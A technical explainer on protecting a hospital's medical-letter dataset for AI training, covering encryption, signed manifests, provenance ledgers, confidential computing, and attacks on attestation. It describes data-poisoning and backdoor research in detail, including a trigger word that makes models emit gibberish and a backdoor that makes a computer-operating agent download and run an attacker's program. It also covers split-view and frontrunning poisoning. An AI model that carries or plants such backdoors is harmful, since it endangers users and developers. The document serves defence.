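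Destroying a key is also a way to delete data. The NSA guidance lists this "cryptographic erase" beside overwriting as a method of clearing drives before reuse or disposal. It suits rented machines particularly well. A cloud provider's storage system keeps several copies of each file and perhaps backups, and the customer cannot find them all, but without the master key every copy is unreadable. The method has three conditions that are easy to miss:

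- The master key must belong to this dataset alone, or the group will lose other files with it.
- Nobody may have kept a plain data key, or a readable copy of the letters in some temporary folder on a training machine.
- The deletion must actually have happened. Cloud key services usually impose a waiting period of days or weeks, because nobody can undo a mistake.

A group that accidentally loses its only master key has in effect deleted its dataset, so it should keep a copy of the key in a second module in another building.

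### Encryption on the network

TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, protects data as it travels. When the group's transfer program contacts the provider's storage server, the two machines do roughly this:

1. They send each other temporary public keys. Each machine combines the other's public key with its own private key, and both arrive at the same secret. An eavesdropper who sees only the public keys can't feasibly work it out.
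2. The server sends its certificate, a file in which a trusted authority confirms that a certain public key belongs to that server. It also signs the exchange so far with the matching private key, which an impostor could not do.
3. The transfer program sends a certificate and signature of its own.
4. Both machines derive AES keys from the shared secret and encrypt everything that follows, with a tag on each piece to reveal any changes.

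Most web browsing leaves out step 3, and users prove their identity later with a password. Including step 3 makes the authentication mutual, so an intruder who has learned a password but lacks the program's private key can't open a connection. The drawback is that certificates expire, and transfers will fail if nobody has renewed them.

Both machines discard their temporary keys after the transfer, so someone who records it and later steals the server's long-term private key still cannot read the recording.

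TLS protects data only between the two endpoints of a connection. At many providers, the connection from outside ends at a gateway, and traffic may continue through the data centre unencrypted. The group's shards are encrypted, but the module sends plaintext data keys to the training machines, so anyone who can read that traffic and copy the storage can decrypt the letters. The group should require mutual TLS all the way from the module to each training machine.

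A large quantum computer could work out the secret in step 1 from the two public keys. No known machine can do this yet, but an attacker can record traffic now and decrypt it when one exists. A letter about a 20-year-old's psychiatric treatment will be sensitive for another 60 years, so for medical data the key exchange is the first thing to replace. In August 2024 the American standards institute NIST published a replacement, ML-KEM, which relies on a mathematical problem that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. Software commonly runs the old and new methods together and combines their secrets, so that an attacker has to break both. The most common combination adds a little over a kilobyte in each direction, which is negligible for a 10-gigabyte transfer.

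The NSA guidance is slightly confusing because it recommends TLS "with AES-256 or post-quantum encryption", as if either were enough. AES-256 should withstand a quantum computer, but if the machines agreed on the AES key using an older key exchange that a quantum computer can break, an attacker with one can recover the key without breaking AES. The group therefore needs both AES-256 and post-quantum key exchange.

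### What a valid login gets

A storage service that encrypts everything on its disks still decrypts data for every request it accepts. Anyone with a working password, token or link therefore receives readable data, whether or not the organisation meant them to have it.

In July 2020 Microsoft's AI researchers published a link on the code-sharing site GitHub for downloading image-recognition models. According to *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, a report by the cloud security vendor Wiz, the link gave access to the entire storage account, including 38 terabytes of private data. The private data included backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords, private keys and over 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. Microsoft's cloud encrypts stored data with AES-256 by default, but this did not protect the files from anyone who had the link.

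The account was set to private, but the link contained a signed token that granted access. The software creates such tokens in the user's browser, so Microsoft's cloud keeps no list of them and an administrator could not see that this one existed. The token was due to expire on 5 October 2021, but the next day somebody extended it to 2051. Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft cancelled it two days later. Fortune (2023) quoted Microsoft as saying that the leak had exposed no customer data.

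The link also let visitors overwrite and delete files. The models were in a format that can run code when someone opens the file, so an attacker could have replaced them with malicious versions and waited for other researchers to download them. Safer formats hold only numbers. Wiz recommends a separate storage account for anything an organisation shares with outsiders, and links tied to a named user, which expire within seven days.

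In January 2025, the security company Wiz examined the internet-facing machines of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and within minutes found a database that accepted commands from anyone, without a login. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret access keys in plain text. DeepSeek promptly closed off access after Wiz reported the problem.

The same kind of mistake was still happening in autumn 2026. *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the news site Cybernews found an exposed storage bucket (a cloud folder with its own access settings) belonging to 302.ai, a single service that offers access to many companies' AI models. The bucket held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) adds that it also held business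 documents. Nobody has confirmed that a malicious visitor got in. A company using 302.ai could have had its queries exposed even if it had carefully vetted the models' makers.

It is hard to say how common this is. *19.6 Billion Files Are Sitting Open on the Internet* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN, a privacy software company, counted 19.6 billion files in 535,480 buckets whose contents anyone could list in March 2026. Going by file names, about 685,000 held credentials and nearly a million were copies of databases. The company did not open the files, and many must be things like website images that their owners wanted to be public. The credential files are more worrying, since few people publish those on purpose.

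Envelope encryption would have helped in a case like Microsoft's if the researchers had encrypted the private files before uploading them and kept the master key elsewhere. Visitors using the link would have received encrypted files and needed a second permission, from the module, to read them. This is the main reason for the hospital group to encrypt its shards itself rather than rely on the provider's default. Envelope encryption wouldn't stop an intruder who takes over a training machine's own account from reading the shards, because that account has both permissions. To limit this risk, the group can give the account access only for the weeks of training, and set an alarm for when it requests keys from the module at an unusual time or rate.

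### Checking that nothing has changed

An intruder who can write to the store may do more harm than one who can only read it. The GCM tag reveals tampering only by people without the data key, and it doesn't show whether a shard is missing or whether somebody has replaced it with last year's version. So the group also makes a signed manifest, a list of everything in the dataset:

1. After removing names from the letters, it computes a hash of each shard with SHA-256, a standard method that produces 32 bytes whatever the size of the file.
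2. It writes the shards' names and hashes into the manifest, with the dataset's version number and date.
3. The person responsible signs the manifest with a private key kept in a hardware module.
4. Before training, each machine checks the signature and the version number, decrypts its shards, computes their hashes again and compares them with the list. If anything differs, training stops.

The hashes take up 10,000 × 32 bytes, or 320 kilobytes. The version number is meant to catch an intruder who restores an old dataset along with its old manifest, whose signature is still valid. The training machines must also get the public key by a separate route. If the key is stored in the same folder as the manifest, the intruder can replace the letters, the manifest and the key together.

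The NSA guidance recommends signing datasets with methods that resist quantum computers. People may rely on a dataset's signature for many years, so this is more urgent for datasets than for TLS, where a forged signature is useless once the connection is over. A typical quantum-resistant signature takes about 3.3 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for an older one, but the extra size is negligible when each dataset has only one signature.

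The same procedure works for model files. Before training, the group downloads a 140-gigabyte base model and should compare the files' hashes with those the publisher signed. After training, it signs the new weights so that it can check them when it copies them back from the cloud and whenever it moves them to another environment.

A Merkle tree lets a machine that needs only one shard check it without fetching the whole manifest. The group joins the 10,000 shard hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 5,000 hashes, then repeats this until a single hash, the root, is left. That takes 14 rounds, because 10,000 is between 2<sup>13</sup> (8,192) and 2<sup>14</sup> (16,384). To check one shard, a machine that already trusts the root needs the hash that was paired with the shard's own in the first round, the hash paired with the result in the second, and so on, which comes to about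 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. The machine hashes the shard, combines the result with these hashes in order, and checks whether it arrives at the root.

This hospital group has little need for the tree, because the full list of hashes takes up only 320 kilobytes. With two billion images, the list would take up 64 gigabytes, but the proof for one image would need only 31 hashes, or just under a kilobyte.

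### A record of where the data came from

A manifest describes the dataset at one moment, so the group also needs a record of which system the letters came from, which version of which program removed the names, and who dropped the duplicates and when. The NSA and its partners recommend keeping this provenance record in a signed, append-only ledger, where people can add entries but not alter old ones. Whoever changes the data signs the change, and the changed version goes in as a new entry. Before each training run, the software checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, staff should stop the run and audit the whole database.

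An administrator can edit old entries in an ordinary database. In an append-only ledger, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so altering an old entry makes every later hash wrong. An administrator with enough access could still recompute every hash from that point on. To detect this, someone else, such as an auditor, should keep a copy of the latest hash and check at the next visit that the ledger still contains it. If the ledger is built as a Merkle tree, the auditor can confirm with a short proof that the new version extends the old one.

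Permanent records conflict with the duty to delete. If the group puts patients' letters into a ledger that nobody can edit, it can't remove a letter when a patient is entitled to have it removed. It is better to keep the letters outside the ledger and record only hashes, names and dates in it. To delete a letter, the group can then write a new shard with the other 199 letters, encrypt it with a new data key, destroy every copy of the old key and sign a new manifest. The ledger will show that the shard changed and who changed it, but not the text of the letter. These steps do not remove what a model has already learned from the letter.

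### Data that was bad from the start

A signature proves that data has not changed since it was signed. If an attacker altered the data before then, the signature covers the altered version and every later check will pass. An attacker who plants harmful examples in training data, which is known as data poisoning, may want to make the model perform worse in general, make it repeat false claims or install a backdoor.

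An attacker can often tamper with data from the web without breaking into any system. The NSA guidance describes two cheap methods, which researchers worked out in 2023. The first, split-view poisoning, targets image datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the images. When the registration of a listed site lapses, an attacker can buy the name and put up different images, so later users don't get what the people who compiled the list saw. The guidance estimates that about 1,000 dollars would often buy control of enough images, and as little as 60 dollars for one dataset. The second method, frontrunning, exploits the snapshots of Wikipedia that are taken twice a month at predictable times. An attacker edits pages shortly before a snapshot, and the bad version stays in the copy that AI developers download even if a volunteer corrects the page an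 hour later. The researchers estimate that an attacker could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

Hashes work against split-view poisoning. If the compilers of the list publish a hash for each image, a downloader can discard any image that no longer matches. This also discards some harmless images, since a site changes a picture's hash just by resizing it. For Wikipedia, the guidance proposes taking pages in random order or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them, though a reviewer may miss a subtle edit.

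Text that a crawler gathers from all over the web is the hardest case. The agencies' main recommendations apply to it unevenly:

| Recommendation | The hospital's letters | Text crawled from the web |
|---|---|---|
| Use authoritative sources and record origins | One records system, with a named author for each letter | The crawler can record an address and a date, but often not who wrote the text |
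| Check hashes | Straightforward | Shows changes after collection only, because there is no trusted earlier version |
| Sign originals and revisions | Staff can sign both | Page authors rarely sign anything, so the developer signs its own copy |
| Keep an append-only ledger | Small enough to be easy | Possible, but large, and it starts only at collection |
| Check for malicious content before use | Doctors can read samples | Too much to read, so developers depend on filters |
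| Obtain a certificate from the supplier | The group is its own supplier | Nobody can certify millions of strangers' pages |
| Encrypt, and delete securely | Essential | Possible, but the text is public anyway |

The NSA and its partners admit most of this. They suggest relying on consensus, for example by accepting an image's caption only when the two appear together on many websites. That makes sense for captions, but most useful text appears in only one place, and an attacker who can post on many sites can fake the consensus. They also advise organisations that lack the resources for proper checks not to use web-crawled data for now.

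The hospital group can't follow that advice for its base model, which was already trained on web data. The guidance tells buyers to ask the model's developer to certify that the training data contained no *known* compromised data, but a developer could honestly sign that without having checked thoroughly.

### How much poison it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that a poisoning attack's success depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned. Under that assumption, large models would be fairly safe, because they train on so much text that an attacker couldn't plausibly write even 0.1% of it. The study was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

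The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, with about 20 tokens of text per weight (a token is a word or part of one). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The aim was for the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The team also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. This made 24 combinations, and the team trained three models for each, 72 in all.

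The researchers gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of the text it wrote. When the trigger raised perplexity by 50, the text was already visibly damaged. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, raising perplexity by over 200 by the end of training, even though the largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

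In fine-tuning, which is closer to the hospital's situation, the number of poisoned examples also mattered most. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to obey harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

The result is solid for what it covers, but gibberish is about the easiest thing to plant and isn't very useful to an attacker. The largest model was small by current standards, and the team didn't give its pretrained models the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Anthropic's own summary of the study adds that attackers' main difficulty was always getting their text into the dataset, more than writing enough of it.

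### Later work

Two studies from 2026 took up these gaps. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the text an attacker posts in website comments would survive into a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages in a large public crawl. When they inserted their own text into copies of those pages, 71.9% of it survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of that passed the filters of an openly documented dataset. At those rates, the attacker's text would get through on about 0.13% of all pages. To get 250 documents through, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages, or place some 6,000 to 7,000 comments if they skipped pages without any. A program could do that. But the comments averaged under 40 words, much shorter than the gibberish documents, so the two results together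 don't show that 7,000 comments would break a model.

Graf and colleagues also trained models on comments that favoured one company over its competitor. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, the highest dose of these comments raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points. Ordinary instruction training cut this to 2.6 points, and larger models generally kept less of the effect than smaller ones.

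Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found nearly the reverse. They planted a more dangerous behaviour, in which a model operating a computer runs a command to download and execute a program from the attacker's website. They poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens of web text, then trained the models on clean data to act as assistants and operate computers. In one version, the trigger was any folder path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's request without the attacker doing anything. The largest model, with 4 billion weights, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of requests containing the trigger, compared with 51.9% for the model with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% for the one with 600 million.

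The trigger probably explains the difference. Instruction training covers how a model talks about many subjects, including companies, so it can remove a general preference. The training data rarely contains the attacker's trigger, so it is unlikely to correct what the model does after seeing it. This is a guess, though, because nobody seems to have directly compared the two kinds of poisoning.

This experiment also used far more than 250 poisoned documents, roughly half a million. Hu and colleagues tried 2,500 documents with a different trigger, a rare string of characters, and the finished model ran the command on 1.4% of prompts. The exact figure means little, because it comes from a single training run and a run with 20 times as many documents gave only 0.8%. All three model sizes were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the number of documents needed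 for a harmful command stays constant as datasets grow. It shows that a harmful backdoor can survive later clean training, which the 2025 study had left open.

Poisoned models in this study scored within a percentage point of clean ones on general tests. The NSA guidance suggests telling an attack from a model's ordinary ageing by how suddenly its performance changes. This check may therefore catch crude sabotage, but not a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet.

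### Diluting the poison

The guidance also suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. The evidence on this is now mixed. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that mixing in clean data can weaken a fine-tuning attack if the defender has enough trusted data. In the 2025 experiments, a hundred times more clean data made little difference. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) showed that adding clean data can make the problem worse.

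In the main experiment, a model instructed to speak German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered 72% of prompts mentioning Michael in German, and none of the prompts that didn't. Training longer on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

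The proposed explanation is that the model can't learn from the poisoned lists alone what to connect the German with, because each contains both the name and the number task. The clean lists contain the task without the name, so the name distinguishes the poisoned lists. The clean data must therefore closely resemble the poisoned data, and unrelated data weakened the effect. The experiments used small models, and some of the effects were modest. When the planted trait was general misbehaviour, its rate under the trigger rose from 6.7% to 15.7%.

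A hospital's letters could well have this structure. If somebody tampered with the letters from one ward, the letters from the other wards would be similar but untampered, and wouldn't contain that ward's name. An inspector who trained a test model on the suspect ward's letters alone might find nothing wrong with the model. So the group should test a model trained on the full mixture, using prompts that name each ward. It shouldn't count on two million good letters to cancel the effect of a few hundred bad ones.

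Each letter has an author and a date in the records system, which gives the group one advantage over a developer that trains on the web. If a doctor notices a strange answer about one ward, staff can use the provenance record to find the letters behind it, who changed them and which versions of the model trained on them. Correcting the letters will not fix those versions, so the group has to withdraw the affected versions and train again from the last base model it trusts, which it can do only if it kept a signed copy.

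## Protecting data while it is being processed

Nobody can train a model on AES-encrypted letters. Training multiplies and adds numbers derived from the text, and AES is designed to remove every pattern that those calculations rely on. The hospital group's training program therefore has to decrypt each shard first, which leaves the letters, their data keys and the weights readable in memory.

On a rented virtual machine, the hypervisor can read and change that memory. It can also read the registers, which hold the numbers the processor is working on, because it saves them whenever it pauses one virtual machine to run another. Anyone who gains control of the hypervisor, including a tenant who breaks out of a neighbouring virtual machine, can therefore copy the letters. A technician with the right equipment could also tap the wires to the memory chips. Cloud providers vet their staff and audit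 what they do, which makes misuse less likely but doesn't reduce the hypervisor's access.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to use hardware to prevent the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's data. The hypervisor still starts the virtual machine, gives it memory and can stop it at any time, but it should be able to read the data only in encrypted form. The industry calls this confidential computing.

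### Intel's, AMD's and NVIDIA's versions

AMD's version for servers is called SEV-SNP. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that a small separate security processor on the chip creates an AES key for each virtual machine. It passes the key to the memory controller, the circuit between the processor and the memory chips. The controller encrypts everything sent to memory and decrypts it when it is read back, so the data is readable only inside the processor chip.

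Encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor from tampering with a virtual machine's memory. The hypervisor assigns physical memory to each virtual machine, so it could restore an old encrypted page or swap two pages without being able to read them. SEV-SNP keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page and at what address, and the hardware checks memory accesses against it.

Intel's TDX does much the same job in a different way. Intel's older system, SGX, protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), a study from the university ETH Zurich, found TDX much easier to use than SGX with complex AI software, because the protected virtual machine runs an ordinary operating system. But a flaw anywhere in that operating system can expose the data.

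Neither TDX nor SEV-SNP covers the GPU, where most training happens. NVIDIA's GPUs have their own confidential mode, which NVIDIA says requires a CPU with TDX or SEV-SNP.

| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | NVIDIA's GPU mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | A virtual machine's memory and registers | The same | The GPU's work and memory, and its links to the processor and other GPUs |
| What enforces it | A special processor mode that stands between the hypervisor and the virtual machine | A security processor, the memory controller and the page table of owners | Security circuits and firmware (built-in software) on the GPU |
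| What it can vouch for | The starting software, plus software loaded later if the virtual machine records it | The starting software | The GPU's firmware and settings |
| Who certifies the signature | Intel | AMD | NVIDIA |

Published accounts of the GPU mode disagree about whether data in the GPU's memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe it as encrypted. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, write that the GPU blocks outside access to a protected part of its memory but does not encrypt the data there. Yin and Wang's account is probably the better one, because it relies on *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, in which Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the system through their own experiments. Disagreement over such a basic fact supports Gu and colleagues' complaint that the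 system is proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

### A confidential job, step by step

Suppose that the group rents a machine with a protected processor and eight GPUs. Its key service, the program that controls the hardware security module with the master key, runs in the group's own data centre. The job would go roughly like this:

1. The group builds an image of the virtual machine, containing an operating system and the training program. It calculates the measurement, a hash of the starting software, that this image should produce.
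2. The provider's hypervisor asks for a new protected virtual machine. The processor creates a memory key, loads the image and measures it.
3. The GPUs start in confidential mode. The virtual machine and each GPU agree on session keys, and each GPU signs a report on its firmware and settings.
4. The virtual machine creates a temporary pair of keys, one private and one public. The key service sends it a random number. The processor then signs a report containing the measurement, the version of its own firmware, and a hash of the random number and the public key.
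5. The key service checks the reports. This check, and the signed evidence behind it, are known as attestation.
6. If everything is in order, the module releases the shards' data keys, and the key service encrypts them with the virtual machine's public key.
7. The virtual machine fetches the encrypted shards and decrypts them in protected memory. It encrypts each batch again for the trip to a GPU, which decrypts it. The GPUs exchange intermediate results over encrypted links.
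8. When training ends, the virtual machine encrypts and signs the new weights before writing them to the provider's storage.

For a report to pass step 5, its signatures must lead back to the chipmakers' own certificates, and its measurement must match the one from step 1. The firmware must not be an old version with known flaws, and debugging must be off because it would let the hypervisor look inside the virtual machine. Matching the random number shows that the report is new, and matching the hash of the public key is meant to show that the key belongs to the virtual machine in the report.

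On AMD's chips, the security processor builds the measurement one page of memory at a time:

D<sub>n</sub> = SHA-384(D<sub>n−1</sub>, h<sub>n</sub>, a<sub>n</sub>, s<sub>n</sub>)

Here D<sub>n</sub> is the measurement after n pages, h<sub>n</sub> is a hash of the page's contents, a<sub>n</sub> is its address, s<sub>n</sub> is its type and permissions, and SHA-384 is a hash function similar to SHA-256 but with a longer output. Each result goes into the next calculation, so changing one byte or loading the pages in a different order changes the final value.

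The measurement covers what the security processor loads at the start: the virtual machine's firmware, the core of the operating system, a small set of initial files and the start-up settings. It doesn't cover a disk that the virtual machine opens later or a program that it downloads. If the training program is on such a disk, somebody at the provider could replace the program and the report wouldn't show the change. One solution is to build a Merkle tree over the disk and put its root in the start-up settings. The core of the operating system, which the measurement covers, then checks each block it reads against the root.

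Many organisations release keys on much weaker evidence. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes the usual arrangement in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. A program presents an account identity, and the key service relies on the Kubernetes control software to have assigned it properly. Anyone who controls that software can give the identity to their own program. Attestation replaces the identity with a hardware signature over the software requesting the key.

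Even the hardware signature may not prove which machine is at the other end of the connection. *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (SC Media, July 2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into TLS connections that include attestation. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and in every case an attacker could let the customer check a genuine server and then receive the customer's data on a compromised one. The flaw affects products in use, including Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. The hospital's step 4 relies on a similar tie, so the group would be wise to accept attestation reports only from particular chips the provider has named in advance.

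### What the protection costs

Protecting data during processing hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang measured large matrix multiplications on NVIDIA's B300 GPU at 99.8% of their normal speed. Moving data between the processor and the GPU takes longer, because the processor has to encrypt the data and copy it to a shared area of memory, from which the GPU fetches it. On the B300, this cut the transfer rate for a single program from about 55 gigabytes per second to 11. Small transfers slow down the most because each transfer has a fixed set-up time.

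Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential AI, which sells confidential computing, so they have an interest in reporting small performance losses, but they designed their test carefully. They used one server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs and Intel's TDX, and ran each job with and without protection on the same hardware, disks and model files. With protection on, well-configured systems answering users' queries produced about 1–3% less output, while those running default software produced 30–40% less.

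The gap comes largely from how the default software copies results from the GPU to the processor. A model writes one token at a time, and after each one the GPU sends back a small result. Normally the GPU starts on the next token during this copy, but in confidential mode it has to wait for the copy to finish. With an 8-billion-weight model, the share of time that the GPU was busy fell from 74% to 57%. Asad and Grunseid moved the copy to a separate thread, a part of the program that can wait without stopping the rest. Together with a few other changes, this reduced the loss on one GPU to below 1%.

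The performance loss is also larger for short answers when several GPUs share a model. The GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data at once when they read a prompt, and a long answer spreads that overhead over more tokens. On eight GPUs, with prompts of 1,024 tokens, the loss was about 1% for answers of 2,048 tokens and 14% for answers of 256. For answers of 512 tokens, which is closer to the length of a discharge letter, it was 10%. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs differed by a couple of percentage points.

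Other teams' results mostly fall in between. Chrapek and colleagues measured a loss of 4–8% on an H100, an older NVIDIA GPU, and the loss shrank as prompts grew longer and the GPU handled more of them at once. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested an H100 on Google's cloud for Anonym, part of Mozilla. Total output fell by 15% with a 7-billion-weight model and by 17.5% with a 30-billion-weight one. They report these drops as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower speed. Users also waited 22% and 28% longer for the first token. Yin and Wang work for Phala, another vendor, and still measured losses of 13–27% in their main tests on the B300.

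| Study | Hardware and software | Output lost |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s, tuned, long answers | About 1.5–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, default software | 34–39% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 on a public cloud | 15–17.5% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300, default scheduling | 13–27% |

The tests used different models and loads, so the table can't be used to rank the GPUs. But Yin and Wang found that the same software and workload lost about 10% on a slower GPU and 26% on the B300. The loss is larger on a faster GPU because it finishes its arithmetic sooner, while the encrypted transfers take just as long. Changing one setting recovered 57% of the loss in their main test, so a buyer should ask which software version and settings a quoted figure comes from. Wang and colleagues suggest planning for 15–25% extra capacity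 and then measuring, which seems sensible for a hospital without engineers to tune the system.

A small model may not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion weights on Intel processors under TDX and SGX. For the 7-billion-weight model, protection reduced output by 5–11% compared with an unprotected physical machine, but the protected systems still produced text faster than people read it. Part of the loss under TDX came from using a virtual machine. The 70-billion-weight model had to be split between two processors, and under TDX it did not produce text faster than people read.

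### Training under protection

Training is harder to speed up by changing settings, because the GPUs have to exchange results throughout. Asad and Grunseid measured an overhead of 10–13% on eight B200s. For a model with 41 billion weights, using bf16, a common 16-bit number format, a training step took 15.8 seconds with protection and 13.95 without, or 1.13 times as long. At that rate, a 30-day run would take about 34 days. With an 8-bit format, a step took 1.24 times as long, which would extend the same run to about 37 days.

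The hospital group's job would fit on such a server. Retraining all 70 billion weights takes about 1,120 gigabytes, plus working memory, and eight B200s have about 1,460 gigabytes. The training would take almost eight days instead of seven.

Larger models need many servers, and results from one server don't show how much protection would slow down a group of them. GPUs in a training cluster normally send data from their own memory straight to the network card, without going through the processor. Confidential mode blocks this on the system Asad and Grunseid tested. The data has to pass from the GPU to its processor, across the network to another processor and on to the other GPU, with encryption along the way. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this longer route slows the system down.

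If two such servers trained the 41-billion-weight model together and swapped their corrections after every step, each swap would involve 82 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, or about 10 for each GPU. A network card that carries 50 gigabytes per second would need 0.2 seconds for those 10 gigabytes, and the encrypted path, at about 10 gigabytes per second, would need one second. By this rough calculation, the encrypted path would add about 5% to the step if everything else went well, but it may not. When Yin and Wang switched off the direct links between GPUs in one machine, the software fell back on a route that managed 10 *megabytes* per second, at which the same 10 gigabytes would take 17 minutes. The largest training runs also split single models across servers, which creates much more traffic than swapping corrections.

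No developer seems to have described a large training run under this protection. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* page mentions that people have used TEEs to "train proprietary AI models", but it names no model and gives no size. The equipment is improving. VentureBeat has covered encryption across a whole rack of machines in Rubin, the NVIDIA generation after Blackwell (which includes the B200 and B300). A new standard called TDISP would let a protected virtual machine use GPUs and network cards directly, without the shared memory area, but it was not yet available on the system Asad and Grunseid used.

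Attestation also has a gap when there are several GPUs. Switches carry the traffic between the B300s in a server, and the provider's software programs those switches. Yin and Wang ran two protected customers side by side, and each saw only its own GPUs. But neither could verify the control software or the routes it had set, so both had to trust the provider for those.

### Attacks with physical access

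*TEE.fail* describes a home-made device that Chuang, Seto and colleagues placed between a server's processor and its memory to record the encrypted traffic. They built it for under 1,000 dollars with second-hand parts and a soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about 170,000 dollars.

On servers that use Intel SGX, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes, so an observer can recognise a repeated value without breaking the AES encryption. The earlier version of SGX for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel simplified the encryption so that servers could protect up to a terabyte.

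The team used such repetitions to recover a key that Intel's attestation depends on, from a machine with all current updates. Anyone with that key can sign a convincing report for any virtual machine, even an unprotected one. The team also passed off an NVIDIA report from another computer as its own, and ran GPU jobs unprotected while passing the checks. It extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest processors. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said it cannot fix the memory encryption on existing chips with an update.

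SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that Intel and AMD both replied that attacks requiring physical access are outside their products' threat model. This accurately describes what they promise, but it is less reassuring to customers who bought the protection so that they would not have to trust the provider, because the provider has physical access to the machine.

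The attacker also does not need access to the machine the hospital rents. They could buy one server, extract its key at home, and forge reports from then on. If an accomplice at the provider, or an intruder in its network, then diverted the hospital's job to that server, the key service would accept the signature as valid and release the data keys.

Physical attacks matter even more to a company that wants customers to run its secret weights on their own machines. If a hospital ran a closed model this way, the developer would need protection from the hospital, which could open the server at any time. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, written with the security company Pattern Labs, treats protecting the model and protecting users' data as separate aims. In September 2026, the company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that ties weights to approved hardware.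 The public demonstration used synthetic evidence, not real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

### An attack by software alone

In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) described an attack that breaks AMD's attestation without physical access. It works on Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. The attacker must control the server's software and be able to replace its firmware, but SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand an attacker with those powers.

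Each chip contains a secret number, the seed. The chip derives its signing key by hashing the seed repeatedly, with fewer rounds for newer firmware. Nobody can run a hash backwards, so an attacker who breaks into old firmware and steals its key should not be able to work out the key for a newer version. Shen and Qin extracted the seed itself. With it they can compute the key for every firmware version and forge a report that the chip is running the latest one.

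AMD published a security notice about the first stage of the attack. It replied that its internal expert saw no need to act on the extraction of the seed, because the attack depends on a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. But customers rely on the report to learn whether a machine has the fix, and the attacker can forge the report. Customers can still refuse Milan chips, because AMD uses a separate certificate for each processor family. Shen and Qin did not show that the attack works on later chips.

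Software flaws in SEV-SNP are fairly common. Shen and Qin list several from recent years, including CacheWarp, which let an attacker undo some of a virtual machine's writes to memory, and RMPocalypse, which interfered with the page-ownership table while the machine was starting. AMD normally responds with new firmware. A key service that never raises its minimum firmware version will keep accepting machines with published flaws.

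### Attesting the data centre

An ordinary attestation report shows what software is running on what kind of chip, but not where the chip is. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding the location. Many servers have a TPM, a security chip that records which software the machine started. In the proposed design, the cloud provider certifies the TPMs in its data centres. The protected virtual machine presents two reports, one from the processor and one from the TPM, and the customer checks that their measurements match. A match is meant to show that both reports came from the same physical machine, and so from one of the provider's data centres.

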